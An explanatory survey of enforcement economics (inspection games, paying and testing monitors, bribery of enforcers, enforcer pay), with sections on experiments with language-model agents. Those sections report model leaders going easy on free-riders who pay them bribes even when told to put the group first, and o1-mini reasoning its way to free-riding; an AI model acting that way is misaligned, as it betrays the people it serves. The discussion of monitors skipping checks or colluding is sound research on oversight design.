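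The result also applies only to increases in fines that already exceed the gain from a violation. If a violation is worth 10, a fine of 8 deters nobody, and raising it to 50 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 20%. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) argued that Tsebelis's conclusion holds only in some situations. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) answered with two richer models, one where the players are unsure of each other's payoffs and one where they have more options. In both, larger penalties again changed how the police behaved but not the crime rate.

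A more serious problem for the result is that some inspectors can commit to a rate in advance. Tsebelis considers police who choose their rate first, and argues that a rate above *g*/*f* cannot last, because drivers would all comply and the police would then want to relax. But if the authority binds itself to check 21 of every 100 encounters, the expected fine is 10.5, which exceeds the gain of 10, so selfish agents all comply. One more check per 100 encounters eliminates all 20 violations. Larger fines also become useful again, since a fine of 100 would let the authority keep full compliance with 11 checks.

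The authority still has to make inspectors carry out checks that never find anything. The government met this condition in Olken's Indonesian audits by announcing the audits in advance and then carrying them out. A software designer can often do the same by writing a program that checks a random 21% of actions and has no payoffs of its own. Laziness returns when the monitors are agents with other work to do, or when someone pays for each check and wants to pay for fewer.

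### What people did in the laboratory

It is also doubtful that people play such an equilibrium. Both options give a player in equilibrium the same expected payoff, so the player gains nothing by choosing exactly the right probability. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the predictions on 196 people in Leipzig.

In the experiment in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), participants first earned money in a quiz, and the experimenters then split them at random into potential thieves and inspectors. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other while one inspector watched each of them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. A check cost the inspector 5 points, and catching a thief paid 10. Everyone played 15 rounds with a fine of 6 points and 15 with a fine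 of 25, and the order differed between sessions.

In equilibrium, the theft rate would be 50% under both fines, while inspectors would check 83% of the time under the small fine and 20% under the large one. The table gives the range covering the middle half of the 15 round-by-round averages.

| | Theft: predicted | Theft: observed | Checks: predicted | Checks: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
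| Fine of 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Fine of 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Fine of 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

Inspectors checked less when the fine was larger, as Tsebelis would expect, but people also stole less. Rauhut's 2006 conference slides report that the larger fine reduced theft by 21 percentage points and checks by 15 points.

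The larger fine deterred theft because inspectors adjusted how often they checked by too little. When the fine was 6 points, they checked slightly more than half the time, so a thief gained 5 points and lost between 3 and 4 on average. When it was 25, the average loss by the same calculation was 8 to 14 points, which exceeded the gain. Inspectors also missed chances to earn points. Under the small fine, a check cost 5 points and returned between 5.4 and 7.2 on average, yet they chose not to check in nearly half of all cases.

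Rauhut and Junker then simulated agents that had no information about their opponents' payoffs and responded only to how often others had stolen or checked in the past. When the agents' decisions had no random component, the rates of stealing and checking swung widely, but their averages matched the equilibrium. The simulation resembled the human data when a random component had about half the weight in each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people's strategic reasoning is limited. If so, larger fines may deter software agents less than they deter people, since even a simple program that learns consistently can end up near the equilibrium.

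The experiment does not show what happens in the long run. Tsebelis accepted that a larger penalty could reduce violations until the police responded. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game, so fifteen rounds may have been too few for them to reach an equilibrium.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for those who comply. In each round, a worker chose high or low effort while an employer decided whether to pay for an inspection. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce shirking in this game and bonuses increase it. This prediction fits Tsebelis's reasoning if the employer collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because both then change the employer's payoffs.

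In the numerical example, adding 20 to a fine that the employer keeps raises the benefit of a catch from 20 to 40, and violations fall from 20% to 10%. If the employer instead owes a bonus of 5 whenever an inspection shows that a worker complied, checking a compliant worker costs 9 instead of 4. The employer is then willing to check only if shirking is more common, so the violation rate rises from 20% to 36%.

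A 2010 working paper by Nosenzo and colleagues contrasts the standard prediction with a simpler one, that people respond directly to their own payoffs. If so, fines and bonuses would both discourage shirking. In the experiment, fines did deter it. The research briefing *Inducing Good Behaviour* reports that bonuses did not make people work harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. The gain went to employers, since workers earned less than they did without fines.

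### Paying monitors only for what they find

Even if paying inspectors more for each catch reduces violations, it cannot eliminate them when violators act strategically, as *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proves. The paper considers a website where agents post content and check one another's posts for violations, such as copyrighted images. The site cannot fine agents, because they can leave and come back under new names. Instead, an agent pays one token to post and can earn tokens by finding bad posts.

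Perfect enforcement is possible if all the bad posts are accidents. Suppose one post in five is bad and a monitor earns five tokens for finding one. A check then earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Agents volunteer as monitors when their tokens run low. Alechina and colleagues show that if there are many agents and they care enough about future posts, there is an equilibrium in which somebody checks every post. In their simulations, the distribution of tokens was stable with 1,000 agents. The scheme works because accidents keep happening, so monitors always have something to find.

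Now suppose agents choose whether to violate. A good post is worth 1 to the poster, and a bad one is worth κ, which is more than 1, if it gets through. The proof that enforcement cannot be perfect takes four steps:

1. Assume there is an equilibrium in which monitors catch every bad post.
2. A bad post then earns the poster nothing while a good one earns 1, so nobody submits a bad post.
3. Monitors can no longer find anything, but checking still costs them effort. A monitor does better by not looking and reporting that the post is fine.
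4. With nobody really checking, a bad post gets through and earns κ. Posters do better by switching to bad posts, which contradicts step 2.

The argument holds for any size of reward, because a monitor collects nothing when there are no violations to find. It assumes that nobody else can tell whether a monitor has checked.

Alechina and colleagues find an equilibrium with as few violations as the designer likes, but not zero. After an agent submits a post, the system asks for a monitor with probability 1 − 1/κ. If a bad post is worth 2 (κ = 2), the system has half of all posts checked. A bad post then earns 2 if it is not checked and nothing if it is, which averages 1, the same as a good post. Posters are indifferent, so they are willing to submit bad posts at whatever rate the designer has chosen. If that rate is 1%, a monitor earns 100 tokens for each bad post found, which averages one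 token per check. Monitors catch half of the bad posts, so the violations that get through make up 0.5% of all posts.

To hold the rate at its target, the system tracks how many posts are bad. In this example, it raises the share of checks to 75% if bad posts rise to 2%, and it stops checking if they fall to 0.5%. It therefore has to encourage violations when they become too rare, because monitors would otherwise have no reason to check.

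The result depends on the generous assumptions that a monitor who looks at a bad post always recognises it and can prove the violation with almost no effort. This leaves little room for framing innocent agents. The system has another equilibrium in which nobody volunteers to monitor and every post goes up unchecked. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the designer announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to play it.

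### Planting violations for the monitor to find

Designers can also give monitors something to find by commissioning violations. Rahman (2010) illustrates this with a restaurant example in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 2012. Ann hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can make that report without counting.

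In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The rarer the planted violations are, the higher the wage for a correct answer must be to make checking worthwhile. Suppose counting costs Bob 1, he earns the same wage for every correct answer, and Ann takes money one night in ten. If Bob always reports a match without counting, he is right nine times in ten, so counting is worthwhile only if the wage exceeds 10. If Ann took money every other night, any wage above 2 would be enough.

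Ann can spend less by paying more for the rarer answer. If a correct report of a mismatch earns 10 and a correct report of a match earns about 1.11, Bob earns 1 on average from guessing either answer. If he counts, he earns 2 on average but puts in effort worth 1, so he is indifferent between counting and guessing. Slightly larger payments would make counting worthwhile, and Ann would pay just over 2 on average instead of 10.

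Rahman uses a similar scheme for a monitor called Robinson and a worker called Friday. The employer usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and Robinson earns his pay by reporting what Friday did. The scheme has several conditions:

- Robinson must not know Friday's instructions, and the employer must be able to commit to the payments.
- Every way that Friday could disobey must change the reports that a monitor would make, at least when the monitor looks. If Friday can play solitaire in a way that looks exactly like work, no scheme of payments will stop him.
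- Robinson and Friday must not collude. If Friday reveals his instructions, Robinson can give the right answer without looking.

The employer does not need to be able to detect every shortcut Robinson takes when monitoring Friday. If a shortcut produces the same reports as proper monitoring whatever Friday does, it still detects Friday's shirking, so the employer loses nothing. This is how Rahman avoids an endless chain of monitors for monitors.

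The employer loses the work that Friday would have done on the days of planned shirking. Rahman suggests replacing the shirking with something harmless for Robinson to report, such as a change in the colour of Friday's socks. The payments may be harder to afford than the lost work. Friday gets paid only when Robinson monitors, so if Robinson monitors one day in ten, each verified day of work must pay ten times as much. The required payments grow without limit as monitoring and planted violations become rarer, so an employer with a fixed budget has to accept more monitoring and more planted violations.

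Organisations already test enforcers and other workers with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and police departments have left wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into those workers judge.

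A designer of a multi-agent system could plant violations in the records that go to an inspector. In the earlier inspection game, suppose the authority selects 21 of every 100 encounters at random and adds 7 fake records that contain violations. The inspector must show evidence to claim a catch. Even if every real agent complies, a quarter of the records now contain a violation, so a check returns 5 on average and costs 4. The inspector therefore reads all 28, and real agents face a 21% chance of a check, which is enough to deter them. The authority pays 140 in bonuses instead of 80, and the 20 real violations disappear. The scheme fails if the inspector can tell the fake records from the real ones.

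### Who punishes when nobody is paid?

Many groups have no inspectors and rely on their members to punish one another. Everyone benefits from the resulting order, but only the members who punish bear the burden of maintaining it. Leaving the punishing to others is called second-order free-riding.

Economists study this with public goods games. Suppose seven players each have 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally. A player gets back only about 0.23 of each token they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Players can then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the target.

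A player who withholds all 20 tokens gains about 15.4, so the others must spend six tokens on punishment to make this unprofitable. If the player then contributes fully in the next round, each of the other six gains about 4.6, or 27.4 in total. But a player who punished alone would spend 6 tokens to gain 4.6. Unless the effect lasts for more than one round, each player does better by letting someone else punish, even though the six together gain much more than the punishment costs.

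In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a rule that requires punishing those who fail to punish. He simulated groups of 20 players who could cheat to gain 3 points, which made each of the others lose 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. Players differed in boldness, their readiness to cheat when others might see, and in vengefulness, their readiness to punish. More successful players left more copies of themselves. Because punishers lost points, vengefulness could die out, and boldness then increased. When players could also punish anyone who had seen cheating and ignored it, the norm against cheating survived in all five runs, though only because the groups started with enough vengefulness.

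Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and could get the opposite result by running the simulation for longer, slightly changing the parameters, or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. The model may also make the problem easier than it is in practice, because a single trait governs both punishing cheats and punishing players who let cheats go. If these were separate traits, players could punish cheats but leave others to punish the lenient, so free-riding could reappear one level higher.

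People are more willing to punish than the selfish model implies. Rauhut and Junker note that in many experiments people punish uncooperative players without any material incentive, which researchers explain by a concern for fairness. In one such experiment (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), players could choose a group with sanctions, meaning both punishments and rewards, or a group without them. By the final rounds, about 93% chose the group with sanctions.

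### Do language models punish free-riders?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted that experiment for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of the game above. At the start of each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions. Members of the group with sanctions had 20 extra tokens, which they could spend on punishing or rewarding others. Each token spent on a reward added one to the recipient's payoff. The agents could not talk, and the experimenters reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation as a punisher.

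The table compares some of the models with the people in the 2006 experiment. A low contribution is 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Low contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
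| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. The models that reason at length before answering (the last four in the table) also contributed less than Llama and GPT-4o. In its stated reasoning, o1-mini calculated that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The contrast between Llama's cooperation and o1-mini's free-riding largely persisted when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's parameters.

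The preference for rewards may mean that the models do not understand deterrence, as the paper suggests, but there are other possible explanations. Llama and GPT-4o had no very low contributors, so they had few obvious targets for punishment. The o1 models had plenty of free-riders, but those agents could avoid punishment by joining the group without sanctions, which they chose more than half the time. A fairer test would put a persistent free-rider in a group where the others could punish it, and record which of them paid to do so.

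Punishment did not always benefit the group either. The agents running o3-mini at its high setting punished the most relative to rewards. They averaged about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. This result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. All the runs date from early 2025, so the models are now well behind the frontier.

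## What does bribery do to deterrence?

An inspector who catches a passenger without a ticket can take a bribe instead of reporting the violation. The passenger would pay to avoid the fine, and the inspector loses nothing by keeping quiet unless the employer rewards reports. If they agree on a bribe smaller than the fine, both are better off. The passenger still pays something, so how much deterrence remains depends on the size of the bribe.

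### The price of an enforcer's silence

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, separate the ways an enforcer can profit from the power to report:

- **Bribery:** the enforcer accepts a payment for not reporting a violation, or for reducing the sanction.
- **Extortion:** the enforcer takes a payment from an innocent agent for not reporting it as a violator.
- **Framing:** the enforcer does report an innocent agent as a violator.

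An officer who demands money from a real offender is also engaged in bribery under these definitions, although many people would call it extortion.

Their basic model leaves out penalties for corruption and rewards for reporting. Once an enforcer has caught a violator who faces a fine *f*, the violator will pay anything less than *f* and the enforcer will accept anything above zero. They settle on a bribe of λ*f*, where λ is the enforcer's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.7 and a fine of $10,000, the bribe is $7,000. λ can be read as the chance that the enforcer, rather than the violator, gets to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The enforcer would demand the whole fine, while the violator would offer next to nothing.

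If enforcers detect a violation with probability *p* and accept a bribe of λ*f* in place of the fine *f*, a violator expects to pay *p*λ*f* instead of *pf*. An enforcer who demands a large bribe therefore weakens deterrence less than one who accepts a small bribe. When λ is close to 1, the violator pays almost as much as the fine, and the main difference is who receives the money.

The earlier four-step example assumed that violators escaped any penalty when a report was dishonest, and it needed a sanction of about 79. If those violators instead pay a bribe worth 70% of the average penalty they would have faced under an honest report, a sanction of about 68 is enough.

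### Charging the innocent

An enforcer who can credibly threaten to frame innocent passengers can charge them too. An innocent passenger would face the same fine as a violator if reported, so the extortion payment is also λ*f*. Polinsky and Shavell use θ for how exposed the innocent are. It is the chance that an innocent agent ends up where an enforcer could frame it, divided by the chance that enforcers detect a violator. They assume that θ is below 1. An agent that would gain *g* from a violation then compares two outcomes:

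1. If it violates the norm, it gains *g* and expects to pay *p*λ*f* in bribes, leaving *g* − *p*λ*f*.
2. If it complies, it gains nothing and expects to pay θ*p*λ*f* in extortion.
3. It violates the norm when *g* − *p*λ*f* is greater than −θ*p*λ*f*, which means when

*g* > (1 − θ) × *p* × λ × *f*

Extortion lowers this threshold by making compliance more expensive, even though it does not make violations cheaper. Deterrence depends on the difference between what violators and innocent agents expect to pay. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence in the same way. If θ were 1, both would expect to pay the same, and no fine would deter anyone.

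In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, a violation does $1,500 of harm, and people's gains from it are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. The largest possible fine is $10,000, the most anyone can pay. Detecting violators with probability *p* costs 10,000*p*², and the best policy without corruption is the maximum fine with a detection probability of 0.11. They set λ at 0.7 and θ at 0.3. The table adds a row for bribery alone and the share of people who violate, both calculated from their formulas.

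| | Largest gain deterred | People who violate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | $1,100 | 45% | −$98 |
| Bribery only | $770 | about 62% | about −$192 |
| Bribery and extortion | $539 | 73% | −$289 |

Welfare here is the average gain from violations, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement. Bribes do not directly affect it because they only move money between people. Welfare is negative even without corruption, because enforcement is costly and some people still do more harm than they gain. With no enforcement, it would be −$500. The drop from $770 to $539 occurs because innocent people have a 3.3% chance of having to pay $7,000, or $231 on average.

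Framing would weaken deterrence more than extortion, because a framed agent pays the whole fine. If enforcers in this example still took bribes from violators but framed innocent people instead of extorting them, complying would cost $330 on average and the threshold would fall to $440. If θ were also larger than λ, complying would cost more than violating.

### Can a larger fine make up for the bribes?

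Deterring gains up to $1,100 again at the same detection rate would take a fine of about $20,400, more than twice what anyone in the example owns. Becker's argument for large, rare fines leads to this position because an authority that follows it raises the fine as far as it can before spending money on detection. The authority could instead raise the detection rate to about 0.22, but enforcement would then cost more than four times as much. In the example this is not worth the money, and the best detection rate stays at 0.11.

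A larger fine can help if the authority has kept the fine below the maximum, for example to reserve heavier sanctions for worse violations. Suppose a $100 fine would be right if violators always paid it, but they pay $50 bribes instead. Raising the fine to $200 raises the bribe to $100, so violators pay the intended amount.

Raising the fine to restore deterrence has drawbacks. Violators who can't or won't bribe anyone now pay $200 for a violation that deserved $100. Extortion payments also double. Polinsky and Shavell add that if people dislike risk, the innocent also suffer from the danger of having to pay. And if enforcers differ in how readily they take bribes, a larger fine can change how many of them do.

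### Failed bribes and honest enforcers

Polinsky and Shavell assume that every bribe that would benefit both sides takes place, but they mention two reasons why one might not. First, a restaurant inspector who has taken money to overlook a health violation could come back and demand more, so the owner may refuse to pay. The inspector can solve this by handing over the evidence, or may keep the bargain to build a reputation for doing so. Second, the two sides can misjudge each other, as when an inspector wrongly thinks the owner is rich and holds out for more than the owner will pay.

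They also assume that all enforcers are willing to take bribes. If half of the enforcers in their example never took bribes or extorted money, and people met enforcers at random, the threshold would be about $820, halfway between the values with and without corruption. Honest enforcers therefore help in proportion to their numbers, but they would help much less if violators could choose which enforcer handled their case.

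Many enforcers accept some bribes and refuse others. *Information, Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Jellal, 2002) models how much each enforcer would suffer if caught taking a bribe, for example through guilt or lost opportunities. A violator cannot observe this and has to decide how much to offer. A larger offer tempts more enforcers but leaves the violator with less.

Suppose these private costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that 40% of bribes are discovered. When a bribe is discovered, the violator pays the fine as well as the bribe, and neither side faces any further penalty.

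| Fine | Best offer | Enforcers who accept | Average loss of a caught violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 60% | 65.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 75% | 77.5 |

Raising the fine by 20 adds only about 12 to a caught violator's loss, because more enforcers take the bribe. Bribery still weakens deterrence, as in the basic model, and a larger fine still deters more. But the largest possible fine is no longer always best. Garoupa and Jellal show that an authority determined to eliminate corruption may do better with a smaller fine when corruption costs more to detect than the original offence, because a smaller fine gives violators less reason to offer bribes.

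A larger fine can even encourage violations if enforcers influence one another. *Casual police corruption and the economics of crime* (Chang, Lai and Yang, 2000) assumes that police officers share a code of honour. An officer caught taking a bribe feels shame, which depends on the officer's own conscience and on how many colleagues are honest. As more officers take bribes, the remaining honest officers would feel less shame if they joined in.

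In one of their settings, 40% of bribes come to light and the two sides have equal bargaining power. Suppose also that the strength of officers' consciences ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and that corrupt officers pay no fine. If the fine for the original offence is 28, corruption can settle at about 62% of officers, and a caught violator loses about 25 on average. If the authority raises the fine to 30, each officer who gives in lowers the shame for the rest until all of them take bribes, and a caught violator then loses only 21. The fine would have to rise to about 36 to restore the earlier deterrence.

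The level of corruption a police force ends up with also depends on how many officers take bribes at the start. At a fine of 28, a force in which more than about 80% of officers already take bribes will become entirely corrupt, while one that starts below this level will settle at 62%.

Chang and colleagues instead emphasise that a higher fine can increase crime even before the force tips into complete corruption. In this setting, that happens once more than 69% of officers are corrupt. But corruption cannot be stable above about 71%, so the effect covers only a narrow range, and the tipping point is the greater danger. They suggest that harsher punishment could backfire in places like India, citing a 1985 estimate that 76% of government tax auditors took bribes. But their model has no stable state at 76% in this setting, and once every officer is corrupt, larger fines deter crime again by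 raising the bribe.

### When people can pay the punisher

Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, treats a bribe as cooperation between two people that undermines cooperation in a larger group. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment on this idea that he published in 2017 with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich.

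The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played public goods games in groups of four to seven. In each round they received 10 points, which they could keep or put into a common pool. One randomly chosen player acted as leader for the round and could use tax money to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader, who then chose whether to punish each player, accept that player's offer, or do nothing. The instructions avoided words like "bribe".

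Depending on the condition, each point in the pool returned either 0.3 or 0.6 points to every player, and each tax point spent on punishment took either 1 or 3 points from its target. The experimenters also tested partial transparency, which showed everyone how much the leader had contributed, and full transparency, which also showed the other players' contributions and offers, without names, and the leader's decision about each.

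Allowing bribery lowered contributions by 25% on average, or 1.4 points per round. This drop is 0.43 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely contributions varied. The table also gives effects in standard deviations. The first column of numbers compares the bribery game with the game without bribes, and the other two show the effect of adding transparency to the bribery game.

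| | Bribery possible | Partial transparency | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Bribery did more damage when leaders were strong, and strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe that weak leaders had. When returns were low, stronger leaders raised contributions in the game without bribes but lowered them in the game with bribes.

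Polinsky and Shavell's basic model predicts the opposite for a violator, because a larger threatened fine leads to a larger bribe, which deters more. The difference may arise because leaders could punish anyone, including a player who had contributed generously but offered no bribe. A point paid as a bribe was also worth a full point to the leader, while a point in the pool returned only 0.3 or 0.6. If leaders punish everyone who does not bribe them, θ is close to 1, and giving leaders more power gives players no extra reason to contribute.

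The same reasoning suggests that it matters who pays the bribes. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022), a mathematical study that builds on the experiment, similarly predicts that the effect of bribery on contributions depends on how readily cooperators and free-riders each offer bribes.

Transparency backfired only with weak leaders and low returns, where partial transparency reduced contributions by a further 0.10 standard deviations. Full transparency had no effect in that condition. It helped in the other three conditions, and with strong leaders and low returns it nearly offset the damage from bribery. Muthukrishna's explanation is that disclosure shows people what others are doing. When most people contribute little and the leader cannot do much about it, players learn that contributing is a bad idea, and perhaps also how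 large a bribe usually is.

These bribes were safer than most because the rules barred a leader who accepted an offer from punishing the player who made it. But the leader changed at random every round, so players could not form a lasting arrangement with a corrupt leader.

### Punishers who live on bribes

Bribes also give enforcers an income, which can sustain enforcement in a group that has no other way to pay them. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) models a large population of contributors, free-riders and punishers who play a public goods game in groups of *N*. Strategies that earn more become more common. Punishers contribute to the pool and pay an extra cost *G* for enforcement. When a punisher meets a free-rider, the punisher takes a bribe worth *b* with probability *k* and otherwise imposes a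 fine.

Without bribes, a punisher always earns *G* less than an ordinary contributor. Punishers therefore die out through second-order free-riding, and free-riders then take over. With bribes, punishers can do as well as contributors if the share of free-riders in the population is

*G* / (*k* × (*N* − 1) × *b*)

In groups of five, with *G* = 0.4, *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, this share is 20%. If the bribe doubles, the share falls to 10%. Larger bonuses for inspectors similarly reduce violations in the inspection game.

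Liu and colleagues show that this balance is stable only if *kb* is greater than (1 − *k*)*B* + *kh*, where *B* is the fine and *h* is what the bribe costs the free-rider. If the punisher receives exactly what the free-rider pays, *b* equals *h*, and the condition becomes 0 > (1 − *k*)*B*, which is impossible. Stable coexistence therefore requires a bribe that is worth more to the punisher than it costs the free-rider, which might be true of a favour but not of cash.

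With cash bribes, the population can cycle. Free-riders displace contributors, punishers who collect bribes displace free-riders, and contributors who avoid the cost of enforcement displace punishers. With other parameter values, free-riders take over permanently. Bribery looks useful in this model partly because the punishers receive no salary.

### Bribery among language models

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) adapted Muthukrishna's game for AI agents and ran it 4,320 times. Each group had five copies of one language model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and kept the same leader for all 15 rounds. In some games, a scripted member replaced one of the copies. A bribe did not guarantee protection, because the leader could accept it and still fine the member who paid it.

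Every agent was told to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders received no further instruction, some were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and some were told to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The fines are averages, in points, from games without public disclosure. The last two columns show how group earnings changed when members could make payments.

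| Leader's goal | Fine on free-riders who offered nothing | Fine on free-riders who offered payment | Earnings, no disclosure | Earnings, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 | −8.4% | −20.2% |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | −5.9% | −11.4% |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 | −5.5% | −8.4% |

Leaders were more lenient towards members who offered them money, even when instructed to put the group first. Members chose whether to make an offer, so the gap in fines may partly reflect other differences between those who offered and those who did not. Leniency could also benefit a leader who stays in charge, because it encourages more offers. In games without disclosure, free-riders whose offers went unpunished offered again and kept free-riding in at least three-quarters of cases.

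The bribes could be very small. In games with a scripted free-rider, leaders concerned only with their own earnings fined free-riders an average of 6.5 points if they offered nothing and 1.2 points if they offered a single point. A member who keeps all 10 points instead of contributing them gains 7, 5 or 3 points, with smaller gains at higher returns from the pool. Going by these averages, and ignoring any fines on contributors, a 6.5-point fine makes free-riding unprofitable at the two higher returns. A 1-point bribe and a 1.2-point fine total only 2.2 points, which leaves free-riding profitable at all three.

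Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered bribes, and their leaders did not reward offers in the same way. Even so, when leaders cared only about their own earnings and there was no disclosure, allowing members to make payments reduced group earnings by 11.5%. These leaders imposed 26% more in fines, while members contributed 16% less. Such rare bribes cannot explain much of this loss. Fines also destroy points in this game, so a leader who resists bribes can still make the group poorer by punishing too much.

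Disclosure let everyone see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. In ordinary groups where members could make payments, it reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's group earnings by 7% under leaders concerned only with their own earnings. It raised Claude Haiku 5.5's group earnings by 9% under leaders who put the group first. The other four combinations of model and goal showed no clear change.

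Disclosure did more harm when the scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. In that case, it reduced earnings by 12% to 15% in GPT-5.6 Luna groups, except under leaders who put the group first, where the change was too small to rule out chance. In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, it reduced earnings by 5% to 9% under all three kinds of leader.

These results are less favourable to transparency than the human experiment, but they average over strong and weak leaders and over high and low returns, so they do not show whether disclosure worked better under the conditions where it helped people. Baltaji and Varshney also disclosed everything at once, which makes it hard to tell whether members were reacting to the free-rider or to the leader's leniency. In the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, earnings fell even though ordinary members hardly ever offered bribes, which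 suggests that seeing a free-rider may be enough to cause the drop.

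## What keeps enforcers honest?

The usual punishment for taking a bribe is dismissal, which does little harm to an inspector who could earn the same wage elsewhere. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) therefore proposes paying enforcers more than other jobs would. Economists have also considered rewarding enforcers for each violation they report, letting them keep the fine, and encouraging the other party to report the bribe. All of these can reduce bribery, but most create new opportunities for abuse, and nearly all need someone honest to catch the dishonest enforcer.

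### A job worth losing

Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out Becker and Stigler's argument as a short calculation. An enforcer earns *w*, could earn *v* elsewhere, and receives an offer of a bribe *b*. With probability *p* the employer discovers the bribe, and the enforcer then loses both the bribe and the job. Refusing the bribe gives the enforcer *w*, while accepting it gives *v* with probability *p* and *b* + *w* otherwise. The enforcer does better by refusing when

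*p* × (*w* − *v*) > (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the bribe is 50 and the employer discovers one bribe in five, the pay premium *w* − *v* must exceed 200. If a dismissed enforcer keeps the bribe, the premium times the chance of dismissal must exceed the whole bribe, so the premium must exceed 250. The premium includes everything the enforcer would lose with the job, such as future wages and a pension. The same monthly pay may therefore deter a young inspector but not one about to retire.

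Premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggest selling the job. A new inspector pays an entry fee of 200 and earns it back through the higher wage, which leaves the inspector with the market wage overall. The employer could then save money by checking very rarely and charging a very large fee, much as Becker's argument favours rare, large fines. But as Olken points out, a large fee tempts the employer to dismiss people without cause. Recruits may also be unable to afford it. An employer could instead hold back pay until late in a career, but *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) shows that this is not a perfect substitute for an entry fee, because a new inspector has not yet built up much to lose.

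The premium also stops working if corruption becomes harder to detect as it spreads. Olken considers a case where the chance of discovery equals the share of officials who are honest. With a premium of 100 and a bribe of 50, officials earn more on average by taking bribes only when more than two-thirds of officials are corrupt. A temporary crackdown that pushes corruption below two-thirds can therefore have a permanent effect, while a pay rise in a force where everybody is corrupt has no effect, because nobody ever loses their job.

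Field evidence on whether higher pay reduces corruption is mixed, according to *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*. In 2010 Ghana doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, and left other officials' pay unchanged. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied the change in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, using records of bribes paid on truck trips in West Africa. According to the World Bank's summary, the police then put more effort into collecting bribes, and both the value of the bribes and the total that drivers gave them rose. A low chance of dismissal could explain why the raise failed to reduce bribery, but not why bribery increased.

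A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires offers some support for combining pay with monitoring. Di Tella and Schargrodsky, as described by Olken, compared the prices that the city's hospitals paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by 14.6% while monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7% below their original level after it eased. Purchasing officers' pay had no measurable effect overall. After monitoring eased, however, prices fell by roughly an extra 2.4% where the officer's pay was 10% higher relative to what they could earn elsewhere. Pay had no clear effect during the most intense phase, perhaps because monitoring alone was deterring most officers.

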